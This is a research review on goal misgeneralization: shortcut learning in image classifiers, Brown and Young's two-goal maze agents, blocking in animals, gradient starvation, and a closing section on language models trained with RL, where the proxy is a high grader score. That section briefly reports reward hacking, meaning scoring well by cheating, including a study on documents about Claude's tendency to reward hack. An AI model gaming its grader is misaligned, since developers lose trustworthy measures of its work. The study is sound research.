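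Reinforcement learning on language models often narrows the policy in this way. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training that concentrates on solutions the original model already favoured and neglects other correct ones, and shows that the choice of clipping rule affects how fast this happens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) followed a search agent whose entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Both papers measure exploration and performance rather than goals, so they show that the conditions for policy confounding exist in language models, but not that it occurs. Researchers could test for it by saving copies of a model during training and running each copy from states that only earlier copies reached.

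## Network size and easily detected features: evidence from image classifiers

Researchers often say that a network's size, or capacity, affects which goal an agent learns. No reinforcement learning study seems to have varied size while keeping the intended goal and the proxy fixed, although Hubinger suggested doing so in 2019.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, came closest to testing how network size affects goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. One traffic simulation rewarded high average speed, although the designers wanted short commutes. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones blocked it to keep the other cars moving fast. The larger networks earned more training reward by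 exploiting this flaw. In goal misgeneralization, the proxy earns no more training reward than the intended goal, so agents lack that incentive to pursue it.

The closest other evidence comes from image classifiers. Langosco and colleagues compare a misgeneralizing agent to a classifier that relies on an unreliable feature, since both do well in training but fail competently elsewhere. In classifier studies, the shortcut feature corresponds to the proxy, the core feature corresponds to the intended goal, and images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer correspond to distinguishing levels.

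### Larger networks and rare exceptions

The best-known result comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which used two image datasets. In CelebA, a network classifies celebrities as blond or not, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, it classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the background is the shortcut because most waterbirds appear in front of water. Each combination of label and shortcut forms a group, and the worst-group error is the test error rate on the group where the network does worst.

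The CelebA models were ten-layer networks with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models were simple classifiers trained on 1 to 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network. Each model was trained in two ways, counting either every image equally or every group equally. Counting every group equally gives the rare exceptions much more weight. The table shows the worst-group errors.

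| Training | CelebA, small | CelebA, large | Waterbirds, small | Waterbirds, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images count equally | over 50% | over 50% | about 44% | about 44% |
| Groups count equally | 25.6% | over 60% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

Larger models had lower average error in every case. They had higher error than smaller models on the worst group only when training gave extra weight to the exceptions. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on that group. Training an agent on randomly drawn levels resembles the top row, so this study gives little reason to expect a larger network to make such an agent more likely to adopt a proxy.

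### Why memorizing can favour the shortcut

The large models classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but failed on new exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues infer that the models had memorized the training exceptions, and that training favours whichever solution requires the least memorizing.

Suppose the background indicates the right bird in 95% of 10,000 training images. The bird itself is harder to identify, so the best general rule based on the bird is wrong in 10% of images, whether or not the background indicates the right bird.

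| Rule | Images it gets wrong | Error if images count equally | Error if groups count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 500 | 5% | 50% |
| Follow the bird | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

A small network that cannot memorize images will have one of these error rates. Using the background gives the lower error if every image has equal weight, and using the bird does if every group has equal weight. A large network can reach zero training error with either rule by memorizing the images that the rule gets wrong. Giving the exceptions extra weight then makes no difference, because their training error is already zero. Using the background requires memorizing 500 images and using the bird requires memorizing 1,000, so the network uses the background and misclassifies almost every new exception.

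Discarding data can reverse this. If the designers keep all 500 exceptions and only 500 of the other images, the background rule still requires the network to memorize 500 images, but the bird rule requires it to memorize only 100. When Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA to 3.4% of its data this way, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

They also prove a version of the argument for linear models with many noise inputs, which vary randomly between examples and so let the model memorize individual examples. Among the solutions that fit all the data, training approaches the one with the smallest weights. With suitably reliable shortcuts, the squared size of the weights is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, but at least a multiple of the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. When at most one example in 2,001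 is an exception, the large model's worst-group error can be at least two thirds, while a model without noise inputs stays below a quarter.

The argument depends on the core feature being noisy. If the bird rule were never wrong, the large network could use it without memorizing any examples, so it should learn that rule. In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the intended goal is correct in every level, so a tendency to memorize as few examples as possible cannot by itself explain why agents learn the proxy.

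*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) fills this gap with an explanation based on learning speed. In its simulation, the core feature always indicates the right class, while the shortcut does so in only 90% of training examples but has a signal five times as strong. The model learns the shortcut first. If the inputs contain no noise specific to each example, the remaining errors push the model towards the core feature, and it ends up correctly classifying new examples in which the shortcut is wrong. If they do contain such noise, the model uses it to memorize the training examples in which the shortcut is wrong. This eliminates the training error, so the model is no longer pushed to learn the core feature.

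### What later studies confirm and limit

Recent work supports the view that classifiers memorize exceptions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often classified all the training exceptions correctly, but in several cases got fewer than 10% right in the worst group of new images. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for memorization inside a network trained on Waterbirds. Removing up to three of its channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on the exceptions but by at most about 2 on the other images. Accuracy on exceptions in the test set stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if those channels stored particular training images.

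However, memorizing explains only part of this network's failure. It correctly classified just 48% of the landbirds on water in the training set and 36% of those in the test set. Most of its errors on that group were already present in training, so it relied on the background even though it hadn't memorized enough examples to reach zero training error.

The claim that larger networks make the problem worse has held up less well. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the width and depth of several image and language models, weighting every training example equally. Larger models never did worse on the worst group. Increasing size made little difference to networks trained from scratch, but it often improved pretrained ones. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained 18-layer network with a pretrained 152-layer one cut worst-group error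 by about 18%.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two shortcuts at once, the background and a nearby object. The correlation between the amount of training data and worst-group accuracy was 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

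In comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 percentage points lower on average. This is weak evidence that size does harm, because the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The comparisons also overlap, since they include every pair of sizes within each of 11 model families and settings. In one group, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then to 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. These models learned from web data rather than from images with a planted shortcut, so the study measures how size relates to robustness in practice more than it tests Sagawa and colleagues' mechanism.

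### Trading predictivity for availability

A network may prefer a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label better. Hermann and colleagues studied this with artificial data in which two hidden features each indicated which of two classes an example belonged to. They varied how well each feature predicted the class and how strongly it appeared in the input, which was their main measure of availability. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the statistically best classifier's reliance on it, so a network that uses a helpful shortcut only as much as that classifier does has no shortcut bias.

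When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one that was easier to detect. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong, they still relied on it too much. In another test, the features were the colours of a circle and a square. An 18-layer image network relied more on the colour of the shape that covered four times as much of the picture, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. These results support salience as an explanation for what the CoinRun critic valued.

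Linear models showed little bias toward easily detected features, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues also prove that a simplified two-layer network has this bias with a common nonlinear unit but not with linear units.

The linear models probably benefited from data in which the features disagreed fairly often. When the features are equally predictive and have the correlation Hermann and colleagues used, they point to different classes in about 12% of examples. If the features almost never disagree, even a linear model can come to rely on the stronger one, as in the earlier explanation of the copied dish channels.

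The effect of depth suggests that parameter count alone doesn't capture a network's capacity. Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of their CelebA network, and a deeper network with the same number of parameters might behave differently. But Pham and colleagues found no harm from depth on realistic images and text, so the effect may depend on one feature being much easier to detect than the other.

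*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines availability and the share of exceptions in one formula. Let *p* be the share of training examples in which the shortcut is right, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and core signals. In a simplified model, the network initially learns the shortcut faster if and only if

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c

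For the network to learn the shortcut first, the shortcut has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature if 5% of examples are exceptions, and more than 1.02 times as strong if 1% are. Once exceptions are rare, making them rarer hardly affects which feature the network learns first. The formula covers only the start of training, so it does not predict which feature the network finally uses.

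*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* trained three kinds of network on images in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on colour far more than on any other feature. Without colour, they relied most on size. This order was stable over ten random initializations, unlike in the yellow-line maze, where changing the seed could reverse a preference. Even when the researchers started a network near a solution based on shape, retraining it after a large enough disturbance to its weights made it rely on colour.

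The parameter counts for colour and shape mentioned earlier came from a search for the smallest network that could learn to classify by each cue with under 1% training error. Size needed about 4,600 parameters, which is between the counts for colour and shape, and 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The researchers argue, as the earlier post on shields and apples did, that more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one. However, they measured complexity with one of the network types whose preferences they wanted to explain. The result may therefore show that networks prefer what is easy for networks to compute, which is close to availability.

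These numbers also suggest how capacity could help. A network too small to recognize shape cannot learn to classify by it, however many training examples contradict the colour rule. Extra capacity makes the harder shape rule possible to learn, but doesn't bias training towards it.

### When levels do not repeat

Memorizing an exception reduces training error only if the network will see that exception again. In many reinforcement learning experiments, it rarely or never does. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* shows how the number of levels matters in CoinRun. The researchers trained a 3-layer network and a deeper one, IMPALA, and measured the percentage of levels each solved:

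| Training levels | 3-layer, training | 3-layer, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks learned much that worked only on those levels. When trained on 16,000, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on the training levels. A larger version of IMPALA did even better. But the coin was always at the far right, so an agent whose goal was to run right would score just as high. The scores therefore show that larger networks generalize their skills better, but they don't show that these networks learn the intended goal.

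Results from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner world are evidence against memorizing as a general cause of goal misgeneralization. Agents there trained on newly drawn levels but still went to the corner when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Bayat and colleagues' simulation without memorizing fits such agents better. It predicts that they learn the proxy first and can later replace it, as some agents in the dish world did with longer training.

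CoinRun provides a further hint. Langosco and colleagues placed coins randomly in 2% of training levels. Their network might have been able to memorize the 800 or fewer levels that distinguished the goals, since IMPALA did much better on 1,000 training levels than on new ones. Instead, the agents became much more likely to fetch coins in new levels.

Memorizing could still matter when training repeats a small set of levels, as prioritized level replay does with its buffer. A large enough network might learn the right moves for the levels in the buffer and still pursue the proxy everywhere else. Replay also gives extra weight to levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing network size did harm under that condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not vary network size, so their success with replay does not rule out memorizing in larger networks.

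Memorization aside, there are arguments both ways about whether a larger network helps an agent learn the intended goal. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that larger networks learned from less experience and generalized better across a suite of games that includes CoinRun. A larger network might also learn more from each of the rare levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and give up the proxy sooner.

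Methods that make large networks work in reinforcement learning may strengthen their preference for simple rules. *SimBa* (2024) introduced a network design with a deliberate bias towards simple functions. Its performance kept improving as it grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters, while a standard network's performance got worse. The same bias could favour a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal, but the reported performance gains don't show whether this happens.

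*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several earlier findings that larger standard networks perform much worse because their training becomes unstable. This instability also complicates the study of capacity, because an agent with a large network that misses the cheese may have failed to learn the maze rather than learned to prefer the corner.

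A direct experiment could train networks of several widths and depths in the corner world, with distinguishing levels making up 1% to 10% of the training levels. Some agents would see new levels throughout, and others would repeat a fixed set. If size matters mainly because larger networks memorize more, they should go to the corner more often than smaller ones only when levels repeat. If depth itself strengthens the preference for easily learned rules, deeper networks should go to the corner more often in both conditions. If larger networks mainly learn more from each example, they should need a smaller share of distinguishing levels before they switch to the cheese. The experiment would need many seeds and should compare only agents that solve ordinary levels equally well.

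## Two goals trained in sequence: predicting preferences from training history

In most of the experiments so far, agents started from random weights and trained for one goal. An agent that has already learned to pursue something else may learn a different goal from the same training. Brown and Young tested this by training agents to reach one coloured shape and then another. They also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on. They studied sequences because language models also go through several stages of training.

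### The mazes and the agents

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. It contains one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent sees the whole maze as a 128-by-128-pixel image. It loses 0.1 points for each step and gains 1 point for reaching the goal. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 200 steps.

Each goal was a black, red or blue cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, which made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps with PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They left out blue second goals because they expected the results to mirror those for red. The main analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage. They trained another 190 agents with distractors, which are extra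 objects that earn no reward, for a total of 298.

Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on each pair and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### Turning choices into scores

Nothing guaranteed that the agents would have consistent preferences. The 108 agents in the main analysis had seen only one object at a time, so training never rewarded them for choosing one object over another. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses without losing any reward in training.

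To check for consistency, Brown and Young used Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each object gets a score V for each agent, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads B by 200 points, the agent chooses A 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead raises this to 91%. An agent that chooses A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time should choose A over C 91% of the time. Brown and Young set the score for reaching neither object to zero, so the agent is more likely to ignore an object with a negative score than to reach it.

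Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Some of the errors may come from noise in the measured preferences. A split of 55 to 45 in 100 episodes is about one standard error from an even split, so the measured favourite could easily be wrong.

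This is good evidence that the preferences are consistent, but the average includes more than the agents that had never faced a choice. It covers nearly all of the 298 agents, and most of those had trained with distractors.

### What agents learn from a single goal

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as redness, by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. After one stage of training, shape generally mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

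The paper plots these averages without giving exact values. However, the predictive model, which is described below, includes an estimate of each feature's strength, meaning how strongly training on that feature makes agents pursue other objects that have it. These are the estimates for the features that appeared in training goals:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
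| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Black is probably a weak cue because the walls are also black, so the colour does little to distinguish a goal from its surroundings. Agents trained on black goals went by shape instead.

Training on one feature could also change how much agents valued another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. In their model, the interaction between diamonds and circles is +1.3, so an agent trained on diamonds should also be attracted to circles, perhaps because the two shapes look alike at 16 pixels across. The interaction between crosses and rings is −1.5, so training on one makes the other less attractive.

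The general preference for shape conflicts with the result from the yellow-line maze, where most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. One difference is that yellow appears in two colour channels, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green each occupy one. An agent that relied on only one of yellow's channels could therefore miss the red line. This may not fully explain the conflict, because in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's regression the channel an agent appeared to rely on accounted for only 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

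The shape of the goal, a diagonal line, is not an obvious explanation either, because a cross consists of two such lines and was the strongest feature in the later study. The networks may matter more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the deep IMPALA design, while Brown and Young used a simpler one with three convolutional layers and larger filters, which cover 8 by 8 pixels in the first layer. A filter of that size can cover half the width of an object, which may make shape easier to learn. Training both networks on the same objects would test this.

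### What the first goal leaves behind

Brown and Young found that an agent's first goal still influenced its preferences after it was trained on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

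The second stage did not penalize these preferences. Each maze contained only the new goal, so no level distinguished "reach the red cross" from "reach red crosses and blue diamonds", and agents with either goal earned the same reward. As a result, agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects.

The results were different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than an agent trained only on a red cross, but it valued crosses much less. Across the two-stage agents, training twice on a shared feature strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agents learned less about the second goal's new feature.

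The order of training therefore mattered. When two goals shared a feature, agents were often much less attracted to crosses if the cross came second than if it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

The learning curves suggest why sharing a feature between the two goals matters. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but in some cases it did not drop, because the agent was already attracted to a feature of the new goal. For example, an agent that goes to anything red can reach a red cross without learning about crosses. Loss of plasticity, in which networks become generally worse at learning as training continues, would not explain the effect of a shared feature, because the agents in this comparison had all trained for the same number of steps before the second stage.

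### Blocking in animals

Psychologists found a similar effect in animals. *Classical Conditioning* describes an experiment by Kamin in which an animal first learned that one signal, such as a light, preceded an electric shock. Kamin then presented the light and a sound together, again followed by a shock. The animal's earlier learning about the light *blocked* it from learning about the sound, so it did not respond when it later heard the sound alone, even though the sound had always preceded a shock.

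Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model in 1972 that explains this. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, conclude that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential. Its rule, as given in *How common is a common error term?*, is

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a signal and the outcome, and ΔV is its change on one trial. The learning rate α depends on the signal, and the learning rate β depends on the outcome. λ is the maximum strength of association that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the sum of V over all the signals present. λ − ΣV is the prediction error, or how much the outcome exceeds what the animal expected.

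Suppose λ is 1 and the animal has fully learned about the light, so its V is 1. When the sound is added, the total is still 1, so the prediction error is zero and the animal learns nothing about the sound. If the animal had met the light and the sound together from the start, with equal learning rates, each would have reached a V of 0.5. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, calls this weaker learning about signals presented together *overshadowing*.

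What an animal learned first can outweigh salience. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape in a season when the tree has no odour. When the tree later has an odour, which is more salient than its shape, the squirrel continues to rely on the shape and learns little about the odour. The agent that trained on a red diamond before a red cross is similar, in that it learned red first even though red is a weaker feature than the cross.

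Researchers dispute how reliably blocking occurs in animals. Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments. According to *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, Soto replied that many of these experiments used signals of the same kind, such as two visual ones, for which several newer models predict little or no blocking. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, also attributes the failures to the experiments' methods. The dispute does not affect the maze results, but it suggests that blocking could be weaker between features that a network confuses, such as diamonds and circles. Training on diamonds already makes agents value circles to some extent.

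### Gradient starvation in networks

Neural networks can show a similar effect within a single stage of training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss learns from each example in proportion to its error on that example, which is one minus the probability it assigns to the correct label. The error is 0.5 when that probability is 50%, and 0.01 when it is 99%. Once the network has learned one feature well enough to be confident, the examples with that feature provide almost no signal for learning any other.

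In the paper's demonstration, the researchers brightened every dog photograph, darkened every cat photograph, and trained a standard network on the result. It classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the original ones, which is worse than guessing. The network had relied on brightness, even though the animals' shapes were still in the training images.

They also proved a limit for a simplified network. Suppose that one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only a share λ of them, and that neither appears in the other class. If training stops once the network's confidence on the class reaches 1 − δ, its confidence in an example with only the rarer feature is at most

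1 / (1 + e^(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

With λ = 0.1 and a required confidence of 99.99%, this is 72%, although the rarer feature identifies the class perfectly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features that differ in strength. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data, and z_j the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the final response to j, that is, if dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker in a simplified, nearly linear network when training couples them slightly. As a remedy, it proposes penalizing large outputs instead of large weights. In a small two-dimensional example, this made the network use both features, whereas longer training and several standard methods did not.

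Gradient starvation resembles overshadowing because both features are present from the start, whereas in blocking one feature has a head start from earlier training. A similar mechanism could operate in reinforcement learning. PPO does not use the cross-entropy loss to choose actions, but once an agent nearly always takes the best action, the probability of that action can rise only slightly. Brown and Young say their results are consistent with gradient starvation, but they did not measure the gradients.

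The effect could also explain why agents keep a proxy that they learn early, such as running right in CoinRun.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's model, *latent policy gradients*, represents an agent by ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. These latent variables, written w, correspond to the four colours and six shapes. The model simulates how they change in training, in four steps:

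1. It describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere.
2. It calculates the object's value to the agent, v = φ · Sw. The saliency matrix S determines how strongly training affects each feature and which features the agent confuses.
3. It converts values into choices. With one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v). With objects a and b, the probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
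4. For each training stage, it adjusts w by 100 steps of gradient ascent on an objective J. The final w of one stage is the starting point of the next.

For a stage with a single object, the objective is

J = P + τ · h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when P is 50%, so it discourages certainty. The constant τ sets how much entropy counts. Without this term, the goal's value would keep rising for as long as training continued. The gradient is

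∇J = (1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ

It is zero when v = 1/τ, so training stops changing the latent variables when the goal reaches that value.

We can work out an update for a red cross by hand. Suppose S has 2 for red, 2 for diamond and 3 for cross on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the agent does not confuse any features. The strengths in the earlier table correspond to the squares of these numbers, which are 4, 4 and 9. Let τ be 0.7 and let all latent variables start at zero. The red cross then has v = 0 and P = 0.5, so the gradient is 1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for red and 1 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for cross.

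With a step size of 0.1, the latent variables become 0.05 and 0.075. Multiplying them by their entries in S gives a value of 0.1 for red and 0.225 for cross. The red cross is now worth 0.325, which raises the probability of reaching it from 50% to 58%. Further updates increase the values of red and cross in the same ratio, 4 to 9, until their total reaches 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The agent then reaches the red cross 81% of the time.

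Running each stage to this end point gives the following values:

| Training goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.44 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

In the middle row, the first stage raises red and diamond to 0.71 each. The red cross therefore starts the second stage at 0.71 and needs only another 0.71. Cross receives 0.49 of this, half of what it gains when the agent trains on a red cross alone. The second stage doesn't change diamond's value, so the agent ends up preferring diamonds to crosses. Reversing the order of the stages reverses that preference. With a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, the order would not affect the result.

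The model's gradient also closely resembles the update in Rescorla and Wagner's model. The factor 1 − τv equals τ(1/τ − v), so learning is proportional to the gap between the goal's maximum value, 1/τ, and the combined value of its features, v. This gap corresponds to Rescorla and Wagner's λ − ΣV, and a feature's strength to their learning rate α.

Geometrically, the settings of w that give a goal the value 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The update direction Sᵀφ is perpendicular to that surface, so a stage run to its end moves w to the nearest point on it. Each stage therefore makes the smallest change to the latent variables that gives the new goal its full value, and old preferences persist if they don't prevent the new goal from reaching that value.

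A distractor can stand in the way. If P_g is the probability of reaching the goal and P_d the probability of reaching the distractor, the direction of the update becomes

(1 − P_g) · Sᵀφ_g − P_d · Sᵀφ_d

Training now lowers the value of the distractor's features, and by more when the agent chooses the distractor more often. A feature that both objects share gains value only in proportion to 1 − P_g − P_d, the probability that the agent reaches neither object. For example, if the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, and the agent always reaches one of them, then red gains no value and the agent has to learn about shape. Such mazes serve the same purpose as distinguishing levels in the grid worlds.

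### How well the model predicts choices

The model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 entries in S, the constant τ, and a common starting value for the latent variables. Brown and Young fitted a single set of values to all 298 agents, which gave τ = 0.698. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

They compared the model with four variants and with random guessing. The table's second column shows the error on goal sequences held out from fitting, and the last two columns show the error on kinds of training that the model had not been fitted to.

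| Model | All agents | Held-out sequences | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Values pairs of features too, but no confusion | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
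| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model had the lowest error in every test. Any model that adds up separate values for features must have an error of at least 0.125 on these agents, even if it is fitted to each agent's own choices. The full model closes 89% of the gap between random guessing and that limit. It had been fitted only to agents with one goal, so its success on two-stage training supports the idea that the second stage follows the same rule as the first, with a different starting point.

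Earlier training clearly matters, because predicting preferences from only the last stage raises the error by about a third. The evidence that order matters is weaker, since ignoring it raises the error on held-out sequences by only 0.002, less than the standard error of 0.003. Order should matter mainly when the goals share exactly one feature. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage sequences without distractors meet that condition, so an average over all agents understates the effect of order in those sequences. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effect of order.

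The model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Counting only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects lowered this to 79.0%. The second figure probably includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, and in those pairs a few episodes can decide which object counts as preferred.

### One seed for each sequence

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the many similar sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. That is reasonable for the averages but not for comparisons between individual agents, since changing the seed could reverse an agent's preference in the yellow-line maze. One such comparison, between the red cross and the red diamond, uses only one agent of each kind.

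Even the averages rest on fewer independent runs than the number of agents suggests. Each of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis began as a copy of one of 12 first-stage networks. If one of those networks learned an unusual preference by chance, the eight agents copied from it could inherit it. Among the single-stage agents, each shape appears in only three goals. Repeating the 12 first stages with new seeds would show how much of the salience ranking is due to chance.

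The study also used one algorithm and one type of network, in small mazes where the goal was always an object with two visible features. The model treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values, which suits such goals but may not suit one such as "collect shields while there are monsters", where the value of one thing depends on another. The model also doesn't include places, so it could not represent the choice between cheese and a corner.

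Training length is another open question. Brown and Young suggest that salience and earlier goals might matter less after much longer training. Under their model, though, old preferences should last indefinitely if nothing in the second stage counts against them, because the updates stop once the new goal reaches its full value. Extending the second stage well beyond 3 million steps and testing the agents at intervals would show whether real networks' old preferences fade anyway.

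## Language models trained with reinforcement learning: the task or the grader

Developers train a language model with reinforcement learning by having it answer prompts and scoring each answer with a grader, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or another model. The intended goal is to do the task well, and the proxy is to get a high score from the grader. If the grader scores every training answer correctly, a model earns the same reward whichever goal it pursues.

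Unlike most agents in the games, a language model has been pretrained to predict large amounts of text before reinforcement learning starts. It can already answer a prompt in many ways, some of which it uses more often than others. In the two-goal mazes, an agent's first goal influenced its later preferences, and pretraining may do the same on a much larger scale. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating. They found that training a model on documents discussing the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to reward hack could make the trained model do so more or less often, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of cheating.

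Researchers can measure how often a behaviour appears in a model's answers before reinforcement learning begins, even though they can't list everything the model learned in pretraining. This frequency matters because training can only strengthen behaviours that the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same point to motives, since the reward can evaluate only those that the model explores.

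### How a trait spreads through a model's answers

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which George Price developed for evolutionary biology in 1970. Let *s* be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let T be the average score over all the answers a model might give. A training update multiplies each answer's probability by a factor ω, so ω is 1.1 for an answer that becomes 10% more likely. The average then changes by

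ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The first term, selection, is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. It is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The second term, transmission, measures changes in a trait's score while the answer stays the same, which can happen when the trait is, for example, a pattern of activity inside the network. It is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the text alone.

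The selection term follows from the definitions. If scores stay fixed, the new average is E[ωs]. The average of ω is 1 because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The change, E[ωs] − E[s], therefore equals E[ωs] − E[ω] · E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s.

The equation refers to ω and not to reward, but a simple learning rule connects them. Suppose ω = 1 + η(R − R̄), where R is an answer's reward, R̄ is the model's average reward and η is a small learning rate. Selection then equals η times the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this covariance is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), where p is the share of answers with the trait, and r₁ and r₀ are the mean rewards with and without it. If answers with the trait earn 0.8 on average and the others earn 0.5, the covariance is:

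| Share of answers with the trait | Covariance with reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.075 |
| 90% | 0.027 |
| 100% | 0 |

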